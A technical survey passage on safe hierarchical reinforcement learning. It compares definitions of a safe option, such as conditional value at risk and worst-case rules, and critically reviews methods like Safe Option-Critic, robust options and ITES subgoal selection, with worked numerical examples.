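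For violations that can repeat, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 − p/n to each unsafe state and −p/n to each safe one, where n is the number of states in the run and p is the acceptable chance of a violation. If the expected total penalty, without discounting, is at most zero, the chance of a violation is at most p. For options, n would have to be the greatest possible length. Like a budget on unsafe steps, this condition may reject an option that is safe enough.

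A designer can separate D from E without changing the costs by using *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst fraction ε of runs. Out of 100 typical runs of D, one of the worst five costs 100 and the other four cost nothing, so they average 20, while the worst five runs of E average 1.

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, apply this measure to options. In the form they use for training, it is the smallest value, over all thresholds v, of

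v + (1/ε) E[ max(0, X − v) ]

For D with ε = 0.05, the threshold v = 0 gives 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20. Raising v by 1 adds 1 to the first term and reduces the second by only 0.2, so 20 is the minimum. For E, the best threshold is v = 1, which gives 1.

They first write the measure as the average cost of all runs at or above the cost level where the worst 5% begins. This agrees with the form that uses the threshold v if costs vary continuously, but not for D. Since 99% of D's runs cost nothing, the worst 5% begins at a cost of 0. Every run is at or above that level, so the average covers all runs and comes to 1, the same as for E. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also defines the measure as an average over runs at or above this level. Safety costs are often all-or-nothing, so the form with v is the safer choice.

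The designer also has to choose ε. Over the worst 5% of runs, an option that has a cost of 20 in one run out of 20 scores 20, the same as D. Over the worst 1%, it still scores 20, but D scores 100. The designer should therefore set ε to about the probability of the rarest accident whose full cost the score needs to reflect.

Hiraoka and colleagues use the measure to deal with inaccurate simulators as well as bad luck. They draw uncertain properties of the simulator from a probability distribution, so the worst runs can include those on an unusually slippery floor. Options trained only for the worst possible floor tend to be overly cautious, while options trained for the average floor may fail badly on a slippery one. Unlike the cost until termination, their loss covers the whole episode, including what happens after an option ends.

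### A rule that covers every run

The strictest definition does without averages. An option o is safe from state s if every state s′ that it can reach with a probability above zero meets two conditions:

- s′ belongs to a set of permitted states
- if the option can end in s′, some option that is safe from s′ can start there

The second condition refers to the definition itself, so the designer has to apply the rule in rounds. At first, every pair of state and option counts as safe. Each round removes the pairs that break a condition. This may leave other options without a safe successor, so the rounds continue until one removes no pairs. Of the five options, only A passes. C would fail in the second round even if it never collided on the way, because the first round removes every option that could follow it.

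A related rule is the cost budget that must hold on every run, which Wachi and colleagues write, here without discounting, as

P(X ≤ ξ) = 1

where ξ is the limit. With a limit of 50 per run, this rule accepts E and rejects D. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much difference it makes in a small task where one action brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and another action avoids further damage. Under a limit of 5 that must hold on every run, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times. Under a limit of 5 on the expected damage, the best policy takes it with probability 5/6 at each step until it chooses the other action. Both policies earn 5 on average, but the second does no damage in a sixth of its episodes and at least 10 units in about 16% of them.

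The worst-case rule can easily reject every option. In the four-room task, no option that starts in the cell below the stairwell is safe, because any move may slip upward into the stairwell. The neighbouring cells are also unsafe, because the agent may slip from them into that cell, and the same argument extends to every cell in the four rooms. The rule therefore rejects even an option that starts in the far corner, though the chance of drifting into the stairwell from there may be tiny.

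To make the rule usable, designers limit which events they treat as possible. De Cooman and Suykens (2025) do this for simulated motorway driving in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*. They use a braking criterion to test their options, which change speed or lane. The criterion assumes that the car and the vehicle in front can brake equally hard. Suppose a car travels at 30 m/s, 50 m behind a lorry at 20 m/s, and both can slow down by 8 m/s every second. The car needs 56.25 m to stop and the lorry 25 m. If both braked fully, the gap would shrink to 18.75 m, which would meet a required minimum of 10 m.

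An option may start only if the manoeuvre passes this test, and it ends as soon as a new prediction fails. The simple prediction puts the car at its target speed and position at once, leaves the rest of the traffic description unchanged, and checks the states in between. A complete lane change takes about five seconds at top speed, so the test must run again at every step.

De Cooman and Suykens also provide an emergency option, which brakes as hard as the safety limits allow and can start in every state, including those that are already unsafe. Its availability therefore does not prove that the second condition holds. The second condition depends on whether braking from the current state would avoid a collision.

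The strongest argument for the worst-case rule is that it protects the agent whatever the upper level prefers, as long as the upper level chooses only options that pass. The rule also requires only a list of possible outcomes or a bound on them, not their probabilities.

The table gives the scores of all five options.

| Option | Controllability, harm not in the reward | Return plus 0.1 × controllability, harm penalised | Safe-completion probability | Expected cost | Average cost of the worst 5% | Worst-case rule |
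|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| B | 0 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Fail |
| C | 0 | −110.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 20 | Fail |
| D | 0 | −10.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 20 | Fail |
| E | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fail |

The measures that stop when the option ends all give C and D the same score, so a designer who uses one of them needs a separate check on where the option ends. With that check, a designer who uses the average of the worst cases would accept A, reject B and C, and prefer E to D, which is what most designers would want here.

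### Why the starting state matters

All the measures above depend on the state as well as the option. When the car is 50 m behind the lorry, the manoeuvre passes the braking test. At 40 m, the same manoeuvre fails because the gap after braking would be only 8.75 m. The statement "changing lanes is safe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state.

Averaging over starting states can hide the dangerous ones. Suppose an option can start in 100 cells, and it always finishes safely from 95 of them but only half the time from the other five. Averaged over all the cells, its probability of finishing safely is 97.5%. But if the policy over options learns to call it mainly from those five cells, nearly half of its runs will contain a violation, even though the option has not changed.

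A designer can use the separate verdicts to shrink the initiation set, for example to

{ s in the initiation set : P(safe | s, o) ≥ 0.95 }

Restricting the option's initiation set would exclude the five dangerous cells and keep the option available in the other 95. Jain and colleagues assume that every option can start in every state and leave restricted initiation sets to future work.

The state must also include the facts that affect safety. In the driving task of Ascari and colleagues, the agent observes whether it is school time, because pedestrians stand on the shortest route only then. The same option from the same cell can be safe in the holidays and unsafe on a school day. If the state left out the time, the learned probability would mix the two situations and be too low for one and too high for the other.

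### Why retraining cancels the verdict

An option's safe-completion probability stays the same when the policy over options changes, but it can change when the intra-option policy changes. If an option learns a faster route one row closer to a hazard, the probability that each step is safe may fall from 99.9% to 99%. Over 20 steps, the safe-completion probability would then drop from 98% to 82%, even though the option still has the same name and goal.

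If retraining changes the policy only slightly, the old measurement still gives a lower limit on the probability of safe completion. Suppose the new policy picks a different action at most 1% of the time in any state. A 20-step run then follows the old behaviour throughout with a probability of at least 0.99²⁰, or 82%. An old safe-completion probability of 0.99 can therefore fall by at most 18 percentage points, to 0.81. This limit is seldom useful, so the designer will usually have to measure again. Under the worst-case rule, the old result gives no such limit, because one new action may take the agent out of the permitted states, even if its probability is small.

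Changing the termination condition has similar effects. An option that runs longer has more chances to fail, and one that stops earlier may end in a state where no safe option can start.

Under some definitions, whether an option is safe also depends on other parts of the agent. Controllability uses estimates of the return after the option ends, so retraining a different option can change it. The worst-case rule depends on which options can follow, and removing one of them may make several other options unsafe. The safe-completion probability and the cost until termination depend only on the option and its environment. De Cooman and Suykens write the manoeuvres by hand, with safety limits on every action, and train only the upper level, so the options are never retrained.

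### What each definition needs in practice

Controllability needs the least preparation, because the agent can calculate it from the rewards and value estimates it already has, without a model of the environment or labels for dangerous states. It is useful when hazards show up as erratic rewards and nobody can list them in advance, but it does not guarantee that the agent will avoid harm. Jain and colleagues added controllability to the objective instead of setting a minimum level for it, because a minimum would have required assumptions about the environment or a value supplied by the user.

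To estimate the safe-completion probability, the designer must supply the probability that each single step is safe, but not a model of how the environment changes. Ascari and colleagues assume that the logical rules behind these step probabilities are correct and that the sensors are free of noise. One of their rules counts stopping as safe in every state, so if a forklift could run into a stationary robot, the estimate would be too high however much data the agent collected. The agent can learn from ordinary steps taken under any policy over options. The designer gets an estimated probability for each state and option, which does not guarantee that the next run will be safe.

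Checking a high probability directly takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an option finishes safely at least 99% of the time from one starting state, a designer needs 299 independent runs without a violation. One hundred runs are not enough, because an option with a 1% chance of a violation per run will get through all 100 without one 37% of the time.

Expected cost requires a safety cost for every step and enough runs for a reliable average. It limits the long-run total, so it suits frequent, minor harm. For rare accidents it has the same data problem, because the average cost over 100 runs of D will often be zero.

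Calculating conditional value at risk requires the whole distribution of costs. *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network to predict the probabilities of a range of cost levels for each pair of nearby start and goal states. At ε = 0.05, only one run in 20 contributes to the average, so estimating it takes far more data than estimating an expected cost. If the simulator is uncertain, the designer must also supply a probability distribution for its unknown properties, as Hiraoka and colleagues do. Constraining this measure limits the average cost of the bad runs, but a single run can still cost much more.

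The worst-case rule requires a model of everything that may happen, but not of how likely each event is. It covers every run as long as the model is right. Test data can reveal errors in the model but cannot prove it right. De Cooman and Suykens, for example, assume that both vehicles can brake equally hard. If the lorry hits a barrier and stops almost at once, that assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. The rule is therefore most useful where the designer can name a reliable safe action, such as stopping in an empty corridor, and knows how much room it takes.

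## Learning options without repeated visits to error states

Once the designer has defined a safe option, the agent still has to learn options that meet the definition. An agent that learns by trial and error usually discovers that a state is dangerous by entering it, so the first few visits may be unavoidable unless someone supplies the knowledge in advance. The designer has more influence over the hundreds of visits that can follow. Both levels of the hierarchy contribute to these visits, and a method that reduces them at one level may not reduce them at the other.

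### Where the visits come from

At the lower level, the cause is an intra-option policy that the agent is still learning. Early in training, this policy picks actions more or less at random. In the cell below the stairwell, an agent that chooses uniformly among the four directions falls in with probability 1/4, while an agent whose finished policy heads right falls in with probability 1/9. Under call-and-return, the unfinished policy also stays in control until the option ends, so the agent may make several bad moves before the upper level can choose another option.

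At the upper level, the policy over options has to try options it has rarely used in the current state to find out which is best. These trials can lead the agent into an error state even if every option does exactly what its designer intended.

Suppose the agent is in a corridor with an error state five cells to its right. It can move left or right, and every move succeeds. If it picks each step at random, it reaches the error state in its first five moves only if all five go right, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. If it instead picks at random between two options, one that goes five cells right and one that goes five cells left, the probability is 1/2. The risk is 16 times as high, even though the primitive actions are the same and both options work as intended.

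The difference shrinks over time, because even a random walk of single steps eventually drifts five cells. If the corridor is long enough on the left, the agent that picks single steps has about a 33% chance of reaching the error state within 25 moves, and the agent that picks options has about a 69% chance.

The difference is far larger if the agent explores only occasionally. Suppose its current policy always goes left, but at each decision it picks a direction at random with probability 0.1. It takes a step to the right with probability 0.05, and five in a row with probability 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. An agent that chooses among whole options by the same rule starts the option that goes right in one decision out of 20.

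A designer can estimate how much each level contributes to error-state visits by training twice, once with both levels learning together and once with only the upper level learning, using finished, fixed options. If the first agent enters error states 1,000 times and the second enters them 400 times, exploration at the upper level accounts for about 400 of the first agent's visits, and unfinished option policies account for most of the other 600. The split is approximate because the upper level makes different choices when the options below it keep changing.

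### Why persistent exploration is still useful

If the corridor had a goal five cells away instead of an error state, the same arithmetic would favour the options. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, built a method on this advantage. They started from the common ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it currently considers best. Any particular sequence of k exploratory actions then has probability

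(ε / number of actions)ᵏ

which shrinks so fast with k that the agent rarely gets more than a few steps away from its usual path.

Their remedy is to pick a random action and repeat it for a random number of steps n, where the probability of choosing n is proportional to 1/n². Each combination of an action and a duration is an option that can start in any state. About 61% of these repeats last a single step, 13% last five or more, and 1% last 60 or more. In the corridor, with ε = 0.1, the agent would begin a run of at least five cells to the right on its first move about once in 150 attempts, compared with once in 3.2 million for ordinary ε-greedy steps.

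Dabney and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks with rare rewards, including a 23 × 23 grid with a single reward diagonally across the room. The agent learned better than with ordinary ε-greedy exploration and reached more of the states early. They then added the method to R2D2, a deep learning agent, and trained it on 57 Atari games. Its median score relative to human players rose from 16.44 to 17.77, and a measure of its shortfall from human performance fell from 0.102 to 0.077. An alternative method, which rewards the agent for novelty, lowered the median to 11.14 and raised the shortfall to 0.151.

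These results measure scores rather than accidents. Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do much worse than ordinary ε-greedy exploration on a grid with many "mines", obstacles that end the episode at once. They suggest ending some long repeats early, perhaps when the estimated value changes unexpectedly. A hard limit on the duration would also be sensible for safety, because a distribution proportional to 1/n² has no finite average.

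Exploration and safety also conflict in a more basic way. Dabney and colleagues want the agent to have some chance of visiting every state-action pair, because convergence to the optimal policy depends on it. That includes pairs in error states, so a designer who rules out visits to those states loses the usual assurance that the agent will eventually find the best policy.

### Restricting the agent to safe controllers

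Abstraction can also work in the opposite direction, by leaving the agent fewer ways to cause an accident. Singh, Barto and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, gave a simulated robot two ready-made controllers, each of which leads to the goal without touching an obstacle. One, π_D, steers the robot away from nearby walls at a right angle, and the other, π_N, steers it parallel to them. The agent learns only how to mix the two:

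action = [1 − k(s)] π_D(s) + k(s) π_N(s), with 0 ≤ k(s) ≤ 1

Singh and colleagues derive the controllers by solving Laplace's equation on a map of the obstacles. The solution is a surface with no dips between the start and the goal, so a robot that always moves downhill cannot get stuck on the way. At a wall, one controller points straight away from it and the other along it, so no mixture of them points into the wall. Elsewhere a mixture can fail only if the controllers cancel each other out, which the algorithm can check for. For example, if one points east and the other points west with equal strength, k = 0.5 leaves the robot standing still.

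In a test with two rooms and a connecting corridor, the agent learned a mixture of the two controllers that was faster than either alone. Singh and colleagues also trained an agent that chose the robot's accelerations directly. It needed more than 20,000 trials to match what the restricted agent achieved in 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times, but its final solution was 6% better than the restricted agent's.

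The paper gives no crash count for the restricted agent, and its guarantee does not strictly cover that agent. The proof assumes a robot that can change its velocity instantly, but the simulated robot had a maximum acceleration, so it could not turn away in time if it approached a wall too fast. Even so, faster learning alone would have prevented most of the crashes. If the unrestricted agent's 200 crashes were spread evenly over 20,000 trials, it crashed once every 100 trials. At that rate, an agent that needed only 100 trials would have crashed about once.

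Lyapunov design is another way to build a set of safe controllers, and Perkins and Barto applied it to reinforcement learning in 2002. The designer chooses a function V that assigns a number to every state, and the agent may use only controllers that lower V. Suppose V is a robot's distance to its goal along the main corridor, and the robot starts at V = 20. Every permitted option lowers V by at least 1 and never raises it on the way, and every error state has a value above 20. As long as nothing can push the robot backwards, it reaches the goal after at most 20 options and never enters an error state, even if it picks among the permitted options at random.

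How much the restriction lengthens the robot's route depends on V. Suppose a lift three cells behind the robot would get it to the goal in eight steps total. Walking back to the lift would raise V to 23, so the robot has to walk the full 20 steps. If V were the true number of steps to the goal by the fastest route, the restriction would not lengthen the route, but a designer who knew that number for every state would hardly need to train the agent.

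Both guarantees require prior knowledge, such as a map of fixed obstacles or a suitable V. The restriction can exclude the best policy, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that a set of options that fits the task poorly can also slow learning.

### How the Safe Option-Critic trains options

Where no safe controllers exist, the agent has to learn its options. Safe Option-Critic (Jain and colleagues, 2021) extends the option-critic, a 2017 method in which an agent learns intra-option policies and termination conditions without subgoals from the designer. Safe Option-Critic trains both on the objective J from the previous section, which adds ψ times the controllability C(s₀, o₀) to the expected return Q(s₀, o₀) from the episode's first state and option.

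Let θ be the adjustable numbers that determine the intra-option policies, and ν those that determine the termination conditions. The agent learns by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each number slightly in the direction that increases J.

For the return, Jain and colleagues use a theorem from the original option-critic:

∂Q(s₀, o₀)/∂θ = Σ d(s, o) Σ [∂π_o(a | s)/∂θ] Q(s, o, a)

The first sum runs over all state-option pairs and the second over actions. The weight d(s, o) is the expected number of steps the agent spends in state s with option o running, with later steps discounted. Q(s, o, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s with option o running. The formula makes actions with high returns more likely at every point in the episode.

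For the controllability term, they assume that the temporal-difference error δ averages zero once learning has settled. The variance is then the average squared error:

C(s₀, o₀) = −Σ π_o₀(a | s₀) δ(s₀, o₀, a)²

The policy could affect this sum by changing the probability of each action or by changing the errors themselves, so the gradient has two terms:

∂C/∂θ = −Σ [∂π_o₀(a | s₀)/∂θ] δ² − 2 Σ π_o₀(a | s₀) δ ∂δ/∂θ

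The last term is zero. The 2021 formula for δ averages over next states, as Q(s, o, a) does, so the next-state values cancel. This leaves only the difference between the observed reward R and the average reward r(s, a):

δ = R − r(s, a)

This is just the noise in one reward, and it doesn't depend on the policy. The full gradient is therefore

∂J/∂θ = Σ d(s, o) Σ [∂π_o(a | s)/∂θ] Q(s, o, a) − ψ Σ [∂π_o₀(a | s₀)/∂θ] δ(s₀, o₀, a)²

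The penalty makes a first action less likely if its reward is noisy. In the 2021 four-room task, entering a frozen cell gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15, so the squared error averages 225. With ψ = 0.1, a first step into a frozen cell lowers the objective by 22.5 on average, nearly half the reward of 50 for reaching the goal. Entering a frozen cell on a later step adds no penalty, because the penalty covers only the first pair of state and option.

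This restriction doesn't matter for the return, since Q(s₀, o₀) covers the rewards of the whole episode, but it does matter for C(s₀, o₀), which covers only a single step. Jain and colleagues argue that the first error still reflects variation in the whole return, because the value estimates change as the agent sees new rewards. That may be true early in training, but the effect fades as the estimates settle.

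The method can still affect behaviour in the middle of an episode if episodes start in different places. In the four-room task, the agent starts in a random cell, so it sometimes starts next to the frozen area. An option's policy in a cell is the same whether the agent starts there or arrives later, so the agent also applies what it learned from those starts when it passes through. In a task that always starts from the same state, most state-option pairs would never come first in an episode.

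The published algorithm also differs from the objective by repeating the penalty for the first pair at every step of the episode, which gives the penalty more weight in longer episodes. A designer who changes the maximum episode length may therefore have to choose ψ again.

The termination update is the same as in the original option-critic. The termination parameters ν do not affect the probabilities of the first action, and they do not affect δ either, because the next-state values cancel. The gradient of C with respect to ν is therefore zero, and only the return matters:

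∂J/∂ν = −Σ d(s′, o) [∂β_o(s′)/∂ν] [Q(s′, o) − V(s′)]

The last bracket is the advantage of continuing the option compared with letting the policy over options choose again. If continuing has a value of 30 and choosing again has a value of 32, the agent becomes more likely to end the option there, whether or not the next cell is frozen.

The policy over options also considers only expected return. Jain and colleagues justify this by assuming that each option's intra-option policy keeps it safe, but this assumption fails if options that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. The penalty addresses intra-option policies that are still being learned, but it does not make the policy over options explore more cautiously.

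### What the Safe Option-Critic experiments found

In the four-room experiment, Jain and colleagues trained agents with four options for 500 episodes of at most 500 steps and repeated the training 50 times. The chosen action took effect with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent moved in a random direction. With a penalty weight of ψ = 0.1, the return varied less across the repetitions than without a penalty, and the average return was the highest of all the weights they tried. In sample runs, the agent with the penalty went around the frozen cells, while the agent without it went straight through them.

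The stated aim was to reduce visits to risky states during learning, but the four-room visit counts come from tests after training. In those tests, the agent without the penalty used both hallways about equally often, while the agent with the penalty favoured the route without frozen cells. The smaller spread of its returns during training suggests that it also entered frozen cells less often then, but does not give a count. The agent had to enter frozen cells to learn that they are noisy, and the paper does not report how often it did so before it started to avoid them.

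The puddle world is a continuous square with a puddle in the middle. Each step moves the agent by 0.05 plus random noise. A step from inside the puddle gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, and reaching the goal in the corner gives 50. With two options and ψ = 0.015, the return again varied less over 50 repetitions, and the agent visited the puddle less often. The visit map averages all repetitions for a single episode, but the paper does not specify which one.

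Jain and colleagues tuned the agents with and without the penalty separately, so the two versions used different learning rates in both tasks. This is a fair way to compare two methods at their best, but the penalty may not account for the whole difference between them.

The unsafe states in these tasks differ from ordinary ones only in how noisy their rewards are, so the experiments do not show that the agent would avoid a stairwell or a live cable.

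For the Atari games, Jain and colleagues added the penalty to a deep learning version of the option-critic with four options. They trained each agent on 80 million frames with five random seeds, then had it play 100 games per seed. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Penalty weight ψ | Ms. Pacman | Amidar | Q*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
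| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

The best penalty weight ψ raised the score by 19% in Ms. Pacman, 22% in Amidar and 5% in Q*Bert. It was 0.10 in the first two games and 0.05 in Q*Bert, where 0.10 was already worse than no penalty. Jain and colleagues picked each game's best weight from the same scores they report, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. They list two exploration rates for the upper level at ψ = 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, but only 0.2 at every other value of ψ, so the penalty may not be the only change.

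The gain in Q*Bert may not be real. If all 500 games per setting count as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 310 points, and the gain of 761 is more than twice that. But games played by the same trained agent are not fully independent, because they share its training. If the spread came entirely from differences between the five training runs, the standard error would be about 3,100 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. The table does not show which case is closer to the truth. The collapse to 298 is far too large for chance differences between runs to explain.

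A low standard deviation can also be misleading. In Q*Bert, it was lowest at the strongest penalty, where the agent scored almost nothing. The standard deviation there was 45% of the average score, compared with 36% without a penalty. Jain and colleagues found that agents with a strong penalty explored less, and an agent that achieves little in every game has scores that vary little. A designer who tunes ψ should therefore look at the standard deviation and the average together.

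None of these games has labelled error states, and their scores do not measure accidents. In a sample game of Ms. Pacman, the agent with the penalty ate power pellets that made the ghosts flee, and it survived longer than the agent without it. This fits the idea that less erratic play is safer, but one game is weak evidence.

### Training options for an inaccurate simulator

Training in a simulator avoids real accidents, but the options may depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. The Safe Option-Critic does not address this problem, because it deals with randomness in a single environment. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018) train options against a set of possible environments, such as the same robot with arms of different lengths.

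At each update, the agent computes the expected value of the next state under every model in the set and uses the lowest. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and five models give next-state values of 10, 9, 8, 6 and 2. An agent that averaged over the models would aim for 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, but the robust agent aims for 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, learning settles at a point where no small change in the policy would improve the worst-case return, though a larger change might.

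This method helps make training safer because the agent acts only in one standard model and calculates the effects of the others from their equations. In the CartPole task, where a cart has to balance a pole, the agent practised with a 0.5 m pole and calculated the worst case over five lengths drawn from between 0.5 and 5 m. It could therefore account for the dangers of a long pole without dropping one, though it still dropped the short pole while learning.

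Robust training was not always necessary. In one CartPole experiment, the agent learned two options, one that always pushed left and one that always pushed right, along with a line that divided the states between them. Options trained in the ordinary way on the 0.5 m pole also balanced all the longer ones. Mankowitz and colleagues think this is because the division was coarse. A longer pole moves differently, but the resulting state is usually on the same side of the line, so the agent still pushes in the right direction.

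A deep network had to learn both CartPole and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing upwards. Ordinary options performed worse as the pole length or arm mass moved away from the training value. Robust options solved both tasks across the range tested. That range was nearly the same as the range in the model set, so the result provides little evidence about how robust options handle changes the designer did not include.

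To avoid too much caution about a very unlikely model, Hiraoka and colleagues minimise the average loss, subject to a limit ζ on the conditional value at risk over the worst fraction ε of runs. Their algorithm works with a combined objective:

L = E[X] + λ ( v + (1/ε) E[max(0, X − v)] − ζ )

where X is the loss over an episode, v is the threshold above which a run counts as bad, and λ is the weight on the limit. After each batch of simulated runs, the algorithm changes the policies to reduce L, adjusts v, and raises λ if the limit is exceeded or lowers it if there is room to spare. With ε = 0.1, it raises v when more than 10% of the runs lose more than v and lowers it when fewer do. The threshold therefore settles where the worst tenth of the runs begins.

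To make this work with options, Hiraoka and colleagues add a number to the state that tracks how far the agent is from the threshold. It starts at v and falls with every loss, much like the remaining budget in the planner of Jamgochian and colleagues. If it is below zero when the episode ends, the agent receives an extra penalty of λ/ε for each unit below zero. For example, if v is 50, λ is 1, ε is 0.1 and there is no discounting, an episode with a loss of 70 has an extra penalty of 200.

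This penalty is part of the values the agent uses to train its intra-option policies, termination conditions and policy over options. An agent that has already lost a lot can therefore learn to end an option early or choose a more careful one. It cannot learn to do either from the Safe Option-Critic's penalty.

The experiments used three simulated robots with random properties, such as body mass and ground friction, and 36 training runs per method. Hiraoka and colleagues compared their method with one that minimised the average loss and two that trained only for bad cases. They set ζ to the best result that any of these three methods achieved in the worst tenth of cases. Their method met that limit in every environment and performed better on average than both methods that trained only for bad cases. In one task, the agent learned one option for running and another for steadying its body,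 and it used the second mainly when the robot had unusual properties.

The loss in these experiments was the negative of the reward, with no separate safety cost. The results show that the worst runs earned more task reward, but not that the robots fell or collided less often. A designer who cares about collisions could apply the same algorithm to a safety cost, but would have to test whether it works as well when that cost is zero in most runs and very high in a few.

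The three methods make different parts of the agent more cautious and require different knowledge.

| Method | What may vary | What the designer must supply | What the caution affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Rewards and moves in one environment | The weight ψ | Intra-option policies |
| Mankowitz and colleagues | The environment, within a fixed set | A set of models | Intra-option policies and the choice between options |
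| Hiraoka and colleagues | The environment and ordinary luck | A probability for each model, ε and ζ | Intra-option policies, termination and the choice between options |

None of these methods limits the number of error-state visits during training. Hiraoka and colleagues' method even needs bad runs to learn from, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot. A designer can therefore train the intra-option policies in simulation, using one of the robust methods if the simulator is uncertain, and fix them before the real robot starts to learn. This removes most of the visits caused by unfinished policies, but the upper level still has to experiment with the options. How often those experiments cause violations depends on the options available. If every option finishes safely 99% of the time from the states where it may start, 1,000 experimental calls will include about 10 with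 a violation, compared with about 180 if the rate is 82%.

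## Setting subgoals that the lower level can reach safely

A designer can test a fixed set of options one at a time before the upper level starts to experiment. This is not possible when the upper level picks subgoals, because each target is in effect a separate option, and a robot on an open floor has infinitely many possible targets. The agent therefore has to learn to choose suitable targets, and its lower level has to reach them safely.

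### Why a reward for arriving ignores the route

In the usual design, the upper level picks a new subgoal every k steps, and the lower level has its own reward for approaching it. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov use the negative distance to the subgoal in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*:

r = −‖φ(s) − g‖

where g is the subgoal and φ converts the robot's full state into the kind of target the upper level can choose, such as a position on the floor. The upper level keeps the reward of the original task, added up over the k steps.

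Suppose the subgoal is five cells to the right, and a live cable lies across the third cell. If the robot goes straight there, its distance from the subgoal after each step is 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so its total reward is −10. The shortest way around the cable takes seven steps and earns at best about −14.8, so the reward favours the dangerous route. A penalty for touching the cable would change this only if it were larger than 4.8.

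The right penalty is hard to find. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) write in *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* that if the penalty is too large, the robot tends to stay at its starting position, which is always safe. If it is too small, the robot heads for the goal without avoiding collisions.

### Safe places with no safe route

Even if the upper level can choose only subgoals in safe places, the route to them may be unsafe. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that collides on its way from one safe subgoal to the next. A planner may also require a movement the robot cannot make, such as a U-turn too sharp for a car.

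Gorbov and colleagues encountered a related problem. When their upper level had only a model of which places were safe, it could learn to choose safe subgoals that were behind an obstacle, so the lower level had to find a long way around.

The usual way of learning from failures can make this worse. Many methods relabel a failed attempt, so that a robot that aimed for one place and stopped at another learns as if it had meant to stop there. This helps the lower level learn how to reach the place where the robot stopped. But in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that relabelling at the upper level makes the agent keep choosing subgoals it cannot reach. In their method, a failed attempt gives the upper level no reward and ends the episode in the training record. A separate entry gives credit for the last waypoint the robot reached.

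The work is about reachability, and a designer would need to change the rule before applying it to a safety cost. This is because an entry with no future reward makes a subgoal unattractive, while one with no future cost would make it look safe.

### How ITES chooses subgoals

Imagine To Ensure Safety (ITES), a method by Gorbov and colleagues, builds on HRAC, an earlier hierarchical method that keeps subgoals within about k steps of the agent.

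HRAC trains a neural network that assigns coordinates to every state. In the version used for ITES, training pushes two states to within a distance of 1 of each other if the agent can get from one to the other in k steps, and at least 1.2 apart if it cannot. The upper level then receives a penalty for choosing a subgoal that is too far away in these coordinates. This *adjacency limit* discourages distant subgoals but does not forbid them.

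ITES adds a *cost model* C(g, s), which predicts the probability that subgoal g is safe, given what the agent observes in state s. The model learns from a balanced mix of visited states labeled safe and unsafe. A place near the edge of a hazard usually gets a lower probability than one in the middle of a safe area, so the upper level learns to keep some distance from hazards.

The cost model rates only the subgoal's location. To account for the path there, Gorbov and colleagues add a *cost critic*, Q_c, which estimates the discounted safety cost from now until the end of the episode if the upper level picks this subgoal. It learns from the cost the agent actually incurs during each k-step interval. A subgoal behind an obstacle therefore gets a high estimated cost if trying to reach it takes the agent through unsafe states.

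The upper level learns by minimising

L = −Q + β₁ L_adj − β₂ C(g, s) + λ Q_c

where Q is the expected task reward, L_adj is the penalty for distant subgoals, and β₁ and β₂ are fixed weights. The weight λ on the cost critic is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the agent adjusts during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + Q_c − d)

where d is the cost budget of the constrained Markov decision process. If the budget is 25 and the critic predicts a cost of 30, λ rises by 5. If the critic predicts 20, λ falls by 5, but never below zero.

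This update compares the expected remaining cost with the whole budget, even when the agent has already used some of it. A robot that has incurred a cost of 20 and expects another 10 passes because only the 10 is compared with the budget, although its total would be 30. Keeping the whole episode within budget therefore depends mainly on the predictions made near its start.

The multiplier saves the designer from choosing one weight, but the others still need tuning. Gorbov and colleagues set β₂ to 800 in their maze and robot-arm tasks and to 10 in simpler driving tasks.

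### How the lower level checks its route

Even with a safe subgoal nearby, the robot may accelerate too hard on the way and enter an unsafe area. ITES therefore trains the lower level with a *world model*, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. Each check has three steps:

1. The agent picks a random number n between 1 and k − 1.
2. It runs its lower-level policy for n steps in the world model.
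3. It uses the cost model to estimate the probability that the last of these imagined states is safe.

The lower level then learns to increase this probability along with its reward for approaching the subgoal.

Gorbov and colleagues found that adding up the predicted cost of every step on the imagined path made training less stable and the agent less safe. They give two reasons. First, the agent has to calculate how a small change to the policy would affect the imagined costs, working backwards through every step. If each step multiplied the effect by 1.5, it would be about 3,300 times as large after 20 steps, and a single update could ruin the policy. Second, the world model's errors accumulate, so its later predictions are less reliable.

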